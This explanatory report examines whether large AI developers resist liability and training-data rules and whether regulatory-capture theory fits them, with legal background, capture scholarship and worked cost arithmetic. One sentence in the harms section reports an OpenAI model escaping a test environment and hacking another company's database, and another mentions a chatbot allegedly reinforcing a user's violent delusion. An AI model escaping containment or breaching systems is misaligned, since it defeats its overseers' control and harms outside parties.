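# Do AI developers resist liability and data rules, and does the regulatory-capture argument apply to them?

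## The firms, the rules and the disagreement

A few companies, usually listed as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. This report calls such companies "large developers", though individual laws set their own thresholds. Legislators in the United States and Europe have proposed or passed laws that would raise these companies' costs. Some of the laws concern liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. Others govern what data a developer may copy or collect to train a system, and what it must disclose about that data. Observers disagree about how the companies respond. Some see an industry resisting any rule that costs it money. Others see established firms welcoming regulation because it will burden smaller rivals more. That is one form of regulatory capture, in which law shifts from serving the public interest towards serving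 the regulated industry.

AI companies need data because of how they make their products. An AI model is a mathematical function containing a vast quantity of adjustable numbers. In the simplest case, Ramakrishnan explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 law-review article, the model takes the opening words of a sentence and predicts the next one. Training adjusts the numbers until the predictions fit a large body of examples. Developers don't write the resulting abilities by hand, so a model that can discuss anything needs examples of nearly everything. They begin with much of the text on the internet, most of which belongs to other people. Ramakrishnan thinks the supply of fresh material may already have run out, and developers increasingly add text generated by other models.

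The finished systems can hurt people who never bought or used them. In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) trace AI harms to capability failures (a self-driving car misjudges a junction), misalignment (a system pursues goals that conflict with its user's) and malicious use. A bystander can be the victim in any of these cases. One lawsuit that Ramakrishnan cites alleges that a chatbot confirmed a man's delusion that his mother was conspiring against him, and that he then killed her. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked another company's database. Unlike a customer, who can cancel a subscription or bargain for a warranty, a bystander has no such leverage over the developer and bears the loss unless the law shifts it to someone else.

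### Who pays for the harm

A road accident shows how the main liability rules differ. If a driver looks down at a phone and hits a cyclist, the cyclist can sue for negligence, but must show that the driver failed to take reasonable care. In England, a claimant must establish that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the required standard, and thereby caused a sufficiently foreseeable loss, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's page *AI liability*. American law is broadly similar. If the driver was careful, the cyclist gets no compensation from the driver, however bad the injury.

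If the driver was careful but the brakes failed, the cyclist can seek compensation from the carmaker under product liability. This law makes commercial sellers pay for injuries caused by a defect in a product's design, manufacture or warnings. The cyclist has to show that the car was defective, but not that the carmaker was careless.

Strict liability in its purest form drops even that requirement. If a contractor is blasting rock beside the road and a stone hits the cyclist, the contractor pays, whatever precautions it took. American courts reserve this treatment for "abnormally dangerous" activities, which Weil and colleagues describe as unusual activities that carry a high risk of harm even when people take reasonable care. Product liability is also strict in that fault is not formally the test, but the need to prove a defect makes it much milder. Ramakrishnan calls it a mixture of negligence-like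 and stricter rules.

The kind of liability that applies to an AI model depends on where the victim sues. In the United States, according to Ramakrishnan, only ordinary negligence clearly applies to developers, because no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. The European Union settled the question in its *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which extends no-fault liability to software and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, and it covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. However, according to the European Parliament's official summary, *Liability for defective products*, claimants can request evidence that the manufacturer holds,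 courts will presume a defect after an obvious malfunction, and a court may accept that a defect was likely where proof is excessively difficult.

The argument over how strict the American rule should be also centres on proof. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, wants strict liability for catastrophic harm from the most powerful systems. It argues that victims cannot prove carelessness when only a few laboratories know the design, training and safety choices. Ramakrishnan replies with the case of a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to steal from a digital wallet. A general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay for the theft, and developers facing many such bills might withhold useful abilities from everyone. Ramakrishnan would keep negligence and let a jury infer carelessness from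 a plain malfunction. Weil and colleagues would apply strict liability to a subset of AI harms. The disagreement is mainly about how much benefit to outsiders a stricter rule would suppress, which nobody has measured.

Two other devices affect how strongly these rules constrain firms. One is a safe harbour, which frees a firm from liability if it meets stated conditions. Under a safe harbour for brakes, for example, a carmaker that passed a yearly inspection could no longer be sued over them. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes the version on offer for AI, which grants immunity in exchange for measures such as outside audits and public disclosure. The reasoning is that a company will be more open about its practices if what it discloses can't help the people suing it. Whether the public gains depends on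 how demanding the conditions are.

Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law on the same matter, and it can remove liability as well as regulation. In 2000 the US Supreme Court ended a lawsuit against Honda over a car that had no driver's airbag, because a federal safety standard was designed to give carmakers a choice of restraints. A federal law can set a ceiling, which stops states from going further, or a floor, which displaces only weaker state rules. Congress had enacted neither for AI by late November 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement as the main federal attempts of the previous year, none of them a statute. How much preemption benefits a company depends on what replaces the state laws, and a federal ceiling that imposes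 few requirements would benefit it greatly.

### Whose material goes in

Liability protects people hurt by a finished system, while data rules mostly protect people whose work or personal details went into making it. For example, a developer's software might copy a picture that a wedding photographer posted online, along with millions of others. The photographer owns the copyright, and the guests in the picture have a privacy interest.

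Copyright law normally requires permission to copy a work. In the United States, a developer may argue in its defence that the copying was fair use. Courts then weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the developer copied and the effect on the market for the original. They decide case by case, after the copying has happened, so a developer that relies on fair use trains its model before it knows whether it needed permission.

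The EU's 2019 copyright directive instead has an exception for text and data mining. Research organisations may copy works for automated analysis if they have lawful access to them. Companies may do so too, unless the owner has opted out, and for online material the opt-out must be machine-readable. In practice, a photographer who does nothing therefore lets companies copy the picture. This default matters because developers use so many works. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) cites a Congressional Research Service report that quotes a scholar who thinks it impossible for a developer to clear billions of rights claims one at a time. One proposed solution is collective licensing, in which an organisation licenses works in bulk and passes payment on to the owners.

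The guests would rely on privacy law, which restricts what companies may do with information about identifiable people even when somebody has already put it online. The facial-recognition company Clearview AI built its database by collecting billions of images from sites such as Facebook. People sued under several states' laws, including an Illinois statute that requires consent before a company collects biometric data, and the case settled for $50 million. Curl and Rozenshtein note that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, has also ordered companies to delete whole models after egregious misuse of data. A company that deletes a photograph from its database may still have to retrain its model to remove the photograph's influence.

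These rights are of little use to a photographer who does not know that the copying happened, which is the argument for requiring developers to disclose their training data. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. California also has a training-data transparency law, which xAI has challenged in court. Developers object that detailed disclosure can expose trade secrets and let competitors profit from research they did not pay for.

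### Paying afterwards and complying beforehand

A liability rule makes a company pay after harm has happened and someone has won a claim. A safety regulation requires the company to act beforehand. For example, a carmaker may have to test brakes to a set standard before selling a car, and an inspector can fine it for failing to do so even if its cars have never hurt anyone. Data law contains both kinds of rule. Copyright holders bring claims after their work has been copied, while disclosure duties apply even to developers that have done nothing wrong.

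In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, the standard economic treatment of the choice, Shavell (1983) weighs four considerations. Liability has the advantage when companies understand their risks better than officials do, because it leaves the choice of precautions to the companies. Regulation has the advantage when a company could cause more harm than it can pay for, which lawyers call being judgment-proof, because the threat of a lawsuit is then weaker. Regulation also has the advantage when victims are unlikely to sue, perhaps because the harm is thinly spread or hard to trace. Administrative cost tends to favour liability, because courts have work to do only when something goes wrong.

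For AI, these considerations conflict. Ramakrishnan observes that technical expertise is overwhelmingly inside the companies, yet a catastrophe could bankrupt any of them. A developer already facing ruin might even take larger risks in the hope of earning its way out. Liability also has a problem of its own, according to Ramakrishnan. A company that investigates the dangers of its product creates evidence against itself, so the prospect of lawsuits discourages research that everyone else needs. Ramakrishnan concludes that AI requires regulation beforehand as well as liability afterwards. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) likewise finds that using the two together is generally better than using either alone.

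The rules that are best for society may not be the ones a company prefers, and compliance rules and liability affect a company's finances differently. A firm can estimate the cost of compliance, budget for it and, as Curl and Rozenshtein point out, typically pass it on to customers. The cost of an accident falls first on the victims, who then have to recover it through courts that may be slow and expensive. Liability may therefore cost a developer nothing for years and then cost more than any compliance department would. A company could reasonably accept one kind of rule and fight the other.

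People do not always distinguish liability from regulation in public debate. Curl and Rozenshtein list California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, among liability frameworks because the state's attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million from a developer that fails to report a safety incident or breaks its own published safety rules. This report classes SB 53 as regulation because the attorney general can bring such a case even if nobody was hurt.

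### What people say the firms are doing

Three claims run through the dispute, and people often argue about them as though they were one.

The simplest explanation is that firms resist rules that cost them money. The Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) accuses developers of arguing, when their models cause harm, that state product-liability laws do not apply to them. The group's companion paper on strict liability adds that developers use contracts to shift responsibility onto smaller businesses, which have little ability to test or repair the underlying model. Both papers promote model legislation, so they argue for one side. Companies spent a record $130 million on AI lobbying in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026). That total doesn't show what the lobbyists asked for, since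 a company can pay to block a bill or to help write it.

A second claim is that firms seek rules that protect them from rivals. An audit that is a minor expense for a company with thousands of employees may be more than a start-up can afford, and Curl and Rozenshtein warn that extensive testing requirements can concentrate the market for this reason. That could happen even under a rule that every large developer opposed, but the accusation is that the firms want this effect and work for it. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in start-ups, made it against AI companies' chief executives in a 2023 essay, and David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, made it against Anthropic in October 2025.

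The remaining claim is that opponents of regulation use the word "capture" to defeat rules. A lobbyist who says that a safety bill will crush start-ups gives legislators a public-spirited reason to vote it down, and if they do, the large developers escape the bill too. But people can worry about capture and still support regulation. Ramakrishnan does, and treats the risk of industry capture as a reason to keep lawsuits available alongside regulation, so that victims have another remedy if the regulator fails them.

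A company can resist costly rules and also seek different rules that protect it. It might oppose strict liability but support a licensing scheme, or support a bill's audit requirements while asking for the section that lets victims sue to be removed. The complaint about the word "capture" doesn't settle whether capture is happening, because a charge of capture can be accurate even if it comes from someone who would have opposed the rule anyway.

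## What regulatory capture means and what would show it

The economic theory of capture begins with George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves and that it operates mainly for their benefit, whereas many economists had assumed that governments regulate industries to protect the public. He treated measures that burden an industry, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, as exceptions.

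Stigler thought most industries with political power would rather have the government keep competitors out than give them money. A cash subsidy attracts new firms, and the established ones then have to share it. When he wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed a single new major carrier to start since its creation in 1938. Quotas on imported oil also protected the existing refiners, and Stigler put their cost to Americans at $5 billion a year or more.

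Voters tolerate such policies because each of them loses so little. For about 200 million Americans, $5 billion came to roughly $25 each, too little to make studying oil policy worthwhile, while a refiner with millions of dollars at stake had good reason to study it. According to the economics publication ProMarket (2021), Stigler took from the economist Mancur Olson the idea that compact groups of producers organise more successfully than the public. Members of any group are tempted to let others pay for a campaign that benefits them all, but the temptation is easier to overcome when the group is small and each member has a lot to gain. Wansley (2019) adds that business groups deal with government repeatedly, so they learn how it works, build relationships and can accept a loss now for a gain later.

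Stigler's own evidence was suggestive but uneven. In the early 1930s railways were losing freight to trucks, and every state limited how much a truck could weigh. The limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where railway journeys were longer (so trucks competed with them less) and where the roads were better. Officials protecting the highways would produce the last pattern, but the first two suggest that farmers and railways influenced the limits. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. Stigler also tested whether his theory explained when states began to license occupations such as barbering. Those results were weak, with more than half of the estimated effects statistically insignificant.

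Industries rarely get everything they want. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%. Stigler attributed the difference to the political strength of small firms. In 1976 Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, built a more general theory of how officials balance industry and consumer interests. In his model, an official who sets a price wants political support, which rises with the industry's profits and falls as customers pay more. A small cut from the price that maximises profit barely reduces profit but pleases customers, so the official sets a lower price than the industry would choose. A rule that gives consumers something can therefore still be shaped by industry pressure. According to ProMarket, Peltzman has conceded that Stigler's theory has no role for public-interest campaigners such as Greenpeace.

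In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole shifted attention from votes to information. Suppose Congress pays a water company $100 million a year because it believes the work costs that much, but the true cost is $80 million, and only the company and its supervising agency know this. If the agency keeps quiet, the company keeps $20 million, so it would pay a good deal for the agency's silence. A company whose costs really are $100 million would gain nothing from that silence. In their model, an interest group therefore has more power when it gains from keeping Congress ignorant. Congress can reduce the company's incentive to buy silence by reimbursing actual costs, but then the company has little reason to economise. AI developers have a similar information advantage over officials.

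Later theorists added other channels of capture. Dal Bó's 2006 literature review, *Regulatory Capture*, covers the movement of staff between agencies and industry, lobbying by supplying information, and coercive pressure on officials. Dal Bó described the evidence on the causes and consequences of capture as scarce.

### Blocking rivals and weakening rules

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss try to make the concept testable. They define capture as the process by which an industry, through its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own interests. A single favour to a company would therefore not be enough. The definition covers both the content of a law and how officials apply it.

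Stigler was mainly concerned with entry-barrier capture, in which established firms obtain rules that keep competitors out. In corrosive capture, firms weaken or delay rules, prevent officials from enforcing them, or stop them from passing. One of Carpenter and Moss's examples is preemption in the 1990s and early 2000s, when two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not bind the banks they supervised. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, think industries now press for less regulation considerably more often than for more. One reason may be that all firms can unite behind lower costs, whereas a barrier to entry helps some of them and hurts others.

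In *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a critical review of Carpenter and Moss's book, Wallach points out that earlier theorists would not have counted a failure to regulate as capture. Richard Posner, a judge who contributed to the book, suggests retiring the term. The definition matters because a finding of capture is nearly always an argument for less regulation if only entry barriers count, but the remedy may be a stricter law if weakened rules count too.

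Carpenter and Moss consider deregulation by elected politicians less likely to be capture than deregulation by an agency, because voters can punish politicians for it. So if a company persuades a legislature to reject a bill, that alone does not mean the company has captured the legislature.

Capture also varies in degree. In the simplest version, capture is weak if a rule's public benefits, minus its costs and the loss that capture causes, are above zero, and strong if the result is below zero. Moss and Carpenter also allow for a higher cutoff. For example, if a rule has benefits of 100 and costs of 60, and industry influence causes a loss of 30, the public still gains 10 and the capture is weak. If the loss is 50, the capture is strong because the public ends up 10 worse off than with no rule.

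Weak capture is a reason to repair a rule, while strong capture may justify repealing or replacing it. If the strong capture is corrosive, replacement makes more sense, because repeal would give the industry the rest of what it wanted. The formula doesn't help with a law that firms blocked, because a law that never took effect has no benefits to add up.

### Capture without bribes

An official can favour an industry without taking anything from it. In informational capture, an industry exploits officials' need for facts. American agencies must consider all the comments they receive on a proposed rule, and the legal scholar Wendy Wagner has described how interest groups use this duty to inundate them with complex material. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, places Wagner's work among several attempts to explain how industries get their way without corruption.

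A regulator can rely on a company's information without being captured. Moss and Carpenter discuss a model by the political scientist Nolan McCarty in which a regulator pursuing the public interest still makes decisions that favour industry, because the subject is complicated and the firms understand it best. The public may nevertheless be better off with that regulator than with a ban or no regulation. Reiss (2014) argues that the word "capture" stigmatises close relationships between agencies and industry that can be useful.

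Cultural capture, Kwak's subject, works through regulators' sympathies. Kwak argues that regulators more readily agree with people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status and people they know socially. Experiments support parts of this account. Trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, even though the army had assigned officers to platoons at random. In a bargaining game, players offered more money to people the researchers had labelled "stars", supposedly for their performance in a trivia quiz.

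None of these experiments involved regulators making policy, but Kwak thinks banking regulators had plenty of opportunity to identify with bankers. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of financial agencies registered as lobbyists. In 2010, when an executive at a large financial institution mistook an official from a bank regulator for someone from the new consumer-protection bureau, the official replied, "No, I'm one of you."

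Kwak accepts that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that such sympathies determined a policy, because an official who has absorbed an industry's outlook will usually also have respectable arguments for it. Some cases of cultural influence also fall outside Carpenter and Moss's definition, which requires that the industry set out to shape the official's outlook and that the resulting policy harm the public.

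### What falls short of capture

Companies lobby constantly, and much of it comes to nothing. In The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, the law professor Cary Coglianese explains that lobbying is easy to observe but its influence is hard to show, because one has to estimate what officials would have done if nobody had lobbied them. Even successful lobbying may do the public no harm, for example when an industry talks an agency out of imposing costs grossly out of proportion to the benefits.

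A firm can also profit from a rule it opposed. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the example of American drug approval, whose costs large companies can bear far more easily than small innovators can. When a firm gains because a rule burdens its competitors more, economists call this "raising rivals' costs". That gain alone doesn't show that the firm sought the rule, or that the public would be better off without it.

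Firms may come to favor a rule once they have paid to comply with it. The economist Kip Viscusi noticed that large companies stopped asking for changes to American limits on cotton dust after meeting them, and inferred that the companies valued the limits as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia or public support could also explain why the limits survived.

Capture is hardest to identify when campaigners and profit-seekers want the same law. Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, observed that businesses often want relief through regulation rather than from it. The title of his *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) refers to American restrictions on alcohol. According to the Independent Institute's summary, Baptists supported the restrictions because they believed alcohol was evil, while bootleggers supported them because they made illegal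 sales more profitable. A politician could give the Baptists' reasons in public and have the support of both groups.

Such an alliance shows who wants a law, but not whether the law is bad. If a ban on Sunday liquor sales reduced drunkenness enough to justify the inconvenience, the public gained along with the bootleggers. Capture would require the bootleggers to divert the law from that purpose, for example by persuading the sheriff to raid only their competitors.

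### What would prove it

Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to establish three things:

- what the public interest requires, in terms specific enough that critics could show the account to be wrong
- that policy moved away from the public interest and towards what the industry wanted
- that the industry deliberately worked for this change, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it

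Showing that an industry had a motive to influence a policy, or benefited from it, is not enough to show capture. Carpenter and Moss require more evidence because they think people diagnose capture far too readily. Stigler had recommended inferring a policy's purpose from its effects. But every policy benefits somebody, as the economist Roger Noll pointed out, so a search for winners will almost certainly find some.

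Scholars have also read too much into documents. In an 1892 letter, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that had created a federal railway regulator. Olney predicted that the regulator would increasingly take the railways' view. The letter shows only what one interested observer expected, but writers have repeatedly quoted it as evidence that even the earliest national regulators were captured.

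The history of radio is a fuller example. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting. Moss and a co-author, Jonathan Decker, found essentially no evidence in the historical record for later writers' conclusion that existing stations had quietly arranged this to keep out rivals. Listeners and manufacturers had supported the decision too, partly because expansion would have made existing radios obsolete. Broadcasters were divided, according to Wallach, and some of the strongest support for expansion came from them.

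These mistakes matter because people who find capture often immediately recommend abolishing the regulation. A weakly captured rule still does more good than harm, so abolishing it because of a poor diagnosis would leave the public worse off.

Critics answer that the standard is too strict to be very useful. Wallach calls the definition exceptionally demanding because people disagree about what the public interest is. Carpenter and Moss's best candidate for capture is the Civil Aeronautics Board, and even there they think the proof that airlines caused the policy is incomplete.

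A deeper objection concerns laws that nobody proposes. If firms convince officials that a problem needs no law, there will be no drafts to compare and no vote to explain. *Regulatory capture's third face of power* (Li, 2023) offers a theory of how this could happen. The "third face" is the power to shape what people want, rather than to win an open argument. In digital trade, officials began with no agenda, and Li argues that lobbyists embedded themselves in policy networks and stretched the idea of the public interest to include their clients' interests. The officials then consented without coercion or overt corruption.

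Carpenter and Moss admit that requiring evidence of intent may cause them to miss real cases. They would count a change in the intellectual climate as capture if firms had deliberately produced it for private benefit and it harmed the public, but they want the same quality of evidence as for anything else. Lowering that standard risks treating every missing law as capture, which would make the theory impossible to disprove. Governments leave most subjects without a specific law, for all sorts of reasons. It seems better to keep the strict standard, while recognizing that a failure to meet it doesn't rule out capture. Influence over the agenda can leave evidence, such as internal strategy papers, abandoned drafts, or a law passed in a comparable country where the industry was weaker.

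### Three invented cases

Suppose a state requires yearly inspections of lifts. The three largest maintenance firms draft an amendment that restricts inspections to people with ten years' service at an established firm. The legislature adopts it and, at the firms' urging, renews it twice. The amendment forces newer inspection firms to close, although accident records show that less experienced inspectors had done the job equally well. This is entry-barrier capture because the firms' lobbying moved policy away from a defensible account of the public interest. If the inspections still do more good than harm, the capture is weak, and the state should drop the amendment but keep the inspections.

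Suppose a state makes dairies test their milk for a dangerous bacterium. The largest dairy lobbies against the rule and loses. Testing adds almost nothing to its cost per bottle, but several small dairies can't afford it and close, and the large one takes over their customers. The large dairy has gained from a rule it tried to stop, which is not capture. Even if it later campaigns to keep the rule, that isn't capture as long as the testing is worth its cost. It would be capture if someone invented an equally good test that small dairies could afford, and the large dairy repeatedly persuaded the state to forbid it.

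The third case is harder. Home batteries occasionally catch fire, and a ministry considers whether manufacturers should pay for the damage regardless of fault. The manufacturers' association lends the ministry engineers, runs training courses for its staff and argues that a voluntary standard would be enough. The officials sincerely come to agree, and nobody drafts a bill. A leaked memo then shows that the association had planned all this to keep a liability law off the agenda.

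The memo proves the industry's intent, and the loans and courses show that it acted, but the case for capture still has two gaps. Fires may be so rare that the law would have cost more than it saved, in which case the officials reached the right answer with help from an interested party. The ministry may also have been unlikely to legislate anyway. The case would be much stronger if investigators found that officials had dropped a draft bill after the engineers arrived, and that a similar law in a neighbouring country had reduced fires at modest cost. Without that evidence, a journalist would be justified in publishing the memo but not in reporting that the industry had captured the ministry.

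## Which rules a large AI firm has reason to oppose

Investigating a charge of regulatory capture requires knowing which rules would make a company richer. Private gain is a poor explanation for backing a rule that costs the company money, and a company that fights a rule that would close its competitors probably isn't looking for a barrier to entry. For most proposed AI rules, simple arithmetic can show whether a company would gain or lose money.

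Suppose a rule would cost a large developer C dollars a year. The rule would also drive some rivals out of business, and D is the yearly revenue that the developer would win from them. Only part of D would be profit, because extra customers need extra computing power and support. If m is the share left over as profit, the developer gains when

m × D > C

This is a simplified form of an argument from antitrust economics. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) asked how a dominant firm could profit by making business more expensive for its competitors. The better-known tactic is to sell below cost until a competitor gives up, but the dominant firm then loses money first, and faster than its competitor does. Raising rivals' costs doesn't require that loss. They point out that a compulsory product standard might exclude rivals and cost the dominant firm almost nothing. They also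 cite an industry-wide wage agreement that raised every firm's costs but hurt the smaller firms most, because they used more labour and less machinery.

### A large firm and a small rival

Suppose a large AI developer has revenue of $10 billion a year and a rival has $50 million. (The real leaders are bigger. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put OpenAI's revenue at $50 billion a year.) The rival makes a profit of $4 million a year and closes if a rule costs it more than that. Half of its revenue, $25 million a year, then goes to the large developer, which keeps 40% of that as profit. The rival's closure is therefore worth $10 million a year to the large developer.

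The table applies five rules to these two firms. For the last rule, the large developer trains on a billion works and the rival, which makes a specialised product, trains on 20 million.

| Rule | Cost to large firm | Cost to rival | Rival closes? | Large firm's net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance cost of $5 million for every developer | $5 million | $5 million | Yes | Gains $5 million |
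| Liability equal to 1% of revenue | $100 million | $0.5 million | No | Loses $100 million |
| Duty costing $5 million, only for firms with revenue above $500 million | $5 million | Nothing | No | Loses $5 million |
| Flat data-licence fee of $20 million | $20 million | $20 million | Yes | Loses $10 million |
| Data-licence fee of 10 cents per work | $100 million | $2 million | No | Loses $100 million |

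Only the fixed compliance cost leaves the large developer better off. It takes 0.05% of the large developer's revenue and 10% of the rival's. That gain disappears if five large developers split the rival's $50 million in revenue equally. Each then makes $4 million in extra profit but pays $5 million in compliance costs, so each would prefer the rival to survive.

Start-ups are also harder to put out of business than the example assumes, because many of them live on investors' money. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reports that the French developer Mistral had about $30 million in revenue and a valuation of about $6 billion in 2025. A $5 million bill would be a nuisance to such a company. The start-ups at risk are those that have not yet attracted investors or have lost their support.

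But D should also include revenue that a rival would have taken later. Suppose the small rival has a 5% chance of growing until it takes $1 billion a year from the large developer. If the rival closes now, the large developer gains another $20 million a year on average, twice what it gains from the rival's present customers. Growth on that scale does happen. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue run rate, which projects recent revenue over a full year, rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025. It reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026, and Anthropic overtook OpenAI. But a $5 million compliance cost would not have stopped a company that already had $1 billion in revenue, so a fixed cost can protect incumbents only from challengers that are still small and short of money.

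The duty that starts at $500 million in revenue can't exclude the small rival, and it might help the rival undercut the large firm. A company approaching the threshold would have a slight reason to stay below it, since crossing would cost 1% of its revenue. The large developer gains nothing from the duty, but it loses so little that an expensive campaign against the duty would make little sense.

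The flat data fee is an example of how a large developer can pay too much for a barrier to rivals. A $20 million fee closes the same rival that a $5 million cost would have closed, but the large developer pays four times as much. It would want the lowest fee that its rivals couldn't afford. It would accept $20 million if the fee closed three such rivals, because their customers would bring it $30 million of profit.

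A fee per work spares the specialist in the table, but it would not spare every small firm, because the number of works a developer needs depends on what it is building and has little to do with how much it sells. If the rival wanted to build a general model of the same quality, it might need the same billion works and owe $100 million, twice its revenue. The large developer would still have reason to oppose the fee, because it would lose $90 million that year, even though the fee would remove its most serious challenger.

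### When rivals stay in business

A rule can also benefit a large firm without driving any competitor out of business. In Salop and Scheffman's model, one dominant firm sets the price and many small firms sell as much as is profitable at that price. If a rule raises the small firms' costs, they sell less and the price rises. The dominant firm gains if, at its existing output, the price rises by more than its average cost does.

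The size of the price rise depends on how much of the market the small firms serve. Let R be the increase in the small firms' marginal cost, which is the cost of making one more sale. Let k be their share of the market, e the responsiveness of customers' demand to price, and s the responsiveness of the small firms' output to price. Then

price rise = R ÷ (1 + e ÷ (s × k))

Suppose e and s both equal 1, so that a 1% price increase reduces demand by 1% and raises the small firms' output by 1%. The rival with $50 million in revenue has about half a percent of the market. If a rule adds a dollar to the rival's cost per sale, the market price rises by half a cent. The large firm gains only if the rule adds about 200 times as much to the rival's cost per sale as to its own.

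If the burdened rivals instead hold 80% of the market, a dollar of extra cost raises the price by 44 cents, and a large firm profits from the rule if its rivals' costs rise by a little more than twice as much as its own. The formula assumes that each rival is too small to influence the price, so it is only a rough guide to a market with five very large firms. Still, it suggests that a large developer has more to gain from burdening other large developers than from burdening start-ups. For example, a restriction on publishing models for anyone to download would hurt a company that publishes its models and help one that sells access, so large developers will probably disagree about rules of this kind.

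A fixed cost, such as an annual audit, doesn't make the next sale more expensive, so it helps the remaining firms mainly by closing competitors or keeping new ones out. Hviid and Olczak observe in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional theory concentrated on variable costs. But many of the AI rules that people accuse incumbents of wanting impose fixed costs.

### Liability, care and the amount of use

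The 1% charge in the table represents strict liability, a rule that makes developers pay for all the harm their systems cause. They would pay much less under a negligence rule. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compares the two rules by the incentives they give to reduce accidents.

Suppose a large developer's systems cause $200 million of harm a year. Spending $20 million on precautions would halve that, and any further precaution would cost more than the harm it prevented. The developer spends the $20 million under either negligence or strict liability. Under negligence it then owes nothing, because it has taken reasonable care, and the victims bear the remaining $100 million. Under strict liability it pays them that amount, so its total cost is $120 million, six times what it would be under negligence.

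Negligence and strict liability also lead to different amounts of use. In Shavell's example, careful taxi drivers owe nothing under negligence for the accidents that still happen, so their fares leave out the cost of those accidents. Because fares are too low, people take too many taxis and more pedestrians get hurt. Under strict liability, the fare includes the expected cost of injuries, and people ride less. For AI, strict liability is in effect a charge on every use of a model, even one built carefully. A developer with a billion users therefore pays far more than an equally careful one with a million.

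The $100 million need not all come out of profit. If every competitor pays the same amount per use, prices rise and customers bear part of the cost. Salop and Scheffman describe conditions in which an equal increase in everyone's costs raises the industry's profits. Entry barriers must protect the industry, customers must be fairly insensitive to price, and the cost of an extra sale must rise by more than the average cost does. A constant charge per use raises both costs equally, so it doesn't meet the last condition.

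In practice a negligence rule also costs firms money, because courts make mistakes and lawyers are expensive. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which proposes a system of insurance for AI, finds that incidents per unit of use appear to be falling while the largest losses are growing. A Minnesota solar company has sued Google over false statements in its AI search results that, by this account, cost the company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Wrongful-death cases could each settle for millions or tens of millions, partly because the defendants are rich. The invented developer could afford ten settlements of $20 million each, which would take 2% of its revenue, but it couldn't know beforehand that there would be only ten.

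A capped fine creates much less of that uncertainty. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) contrasts SB 53 with SB 1047, an earlier California liability bill that the governor vetoed. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is 0.01% of the hypothetical developer's revenue. A company that cared only about cost would much prefer SB 53 to SB 1047, even if it thought both unnecessary.

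### Firms that cannot pay

Liability deters a firm only up to the value of its assets. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets. The company might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in damage, because it stands to lose only the $100 million.

How much limited assets weaken a firm's incentive to take precautions depends on the liability rule. Suppose an accident would cause $100 million of harm, and a $2 million precaution would reduce its probability from 5% to 1%. The precaution is worthwhile for society because it prevents $4 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, it reduces the expected payment of a firm with less than $100 million by 4% of the firm's assets, so the firm will take it only if it has more than $50 million. Under negligence, taking the precaution removes the firm's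 liability and saves 5% of its assets, so the threshold falls to $40 million. A firm with $45 million would therefore take the precaution under negligence but not under strict liability. Shavell proves that the problem is generally milder under negligence.

Uncapped liability weighs most on developers that can pay. Suppose the large developer has assets of $30 billion, the small rival has $20 million, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance every year of causing a $20 billion disaster. The large developer would pay in full, so its expected cost is $20 million a year, or 0.2% of its revenue. The rival can lose only its $20 million, so its expected cost is $20,000 a year, or 0.04% of its revenue. The rival can therefore charge less, and liability may shift customers to the firm less able to compensate victims. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) identifies this problem among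 start-ups selling AI legal help, which often have little money and also limit their liability by contract.

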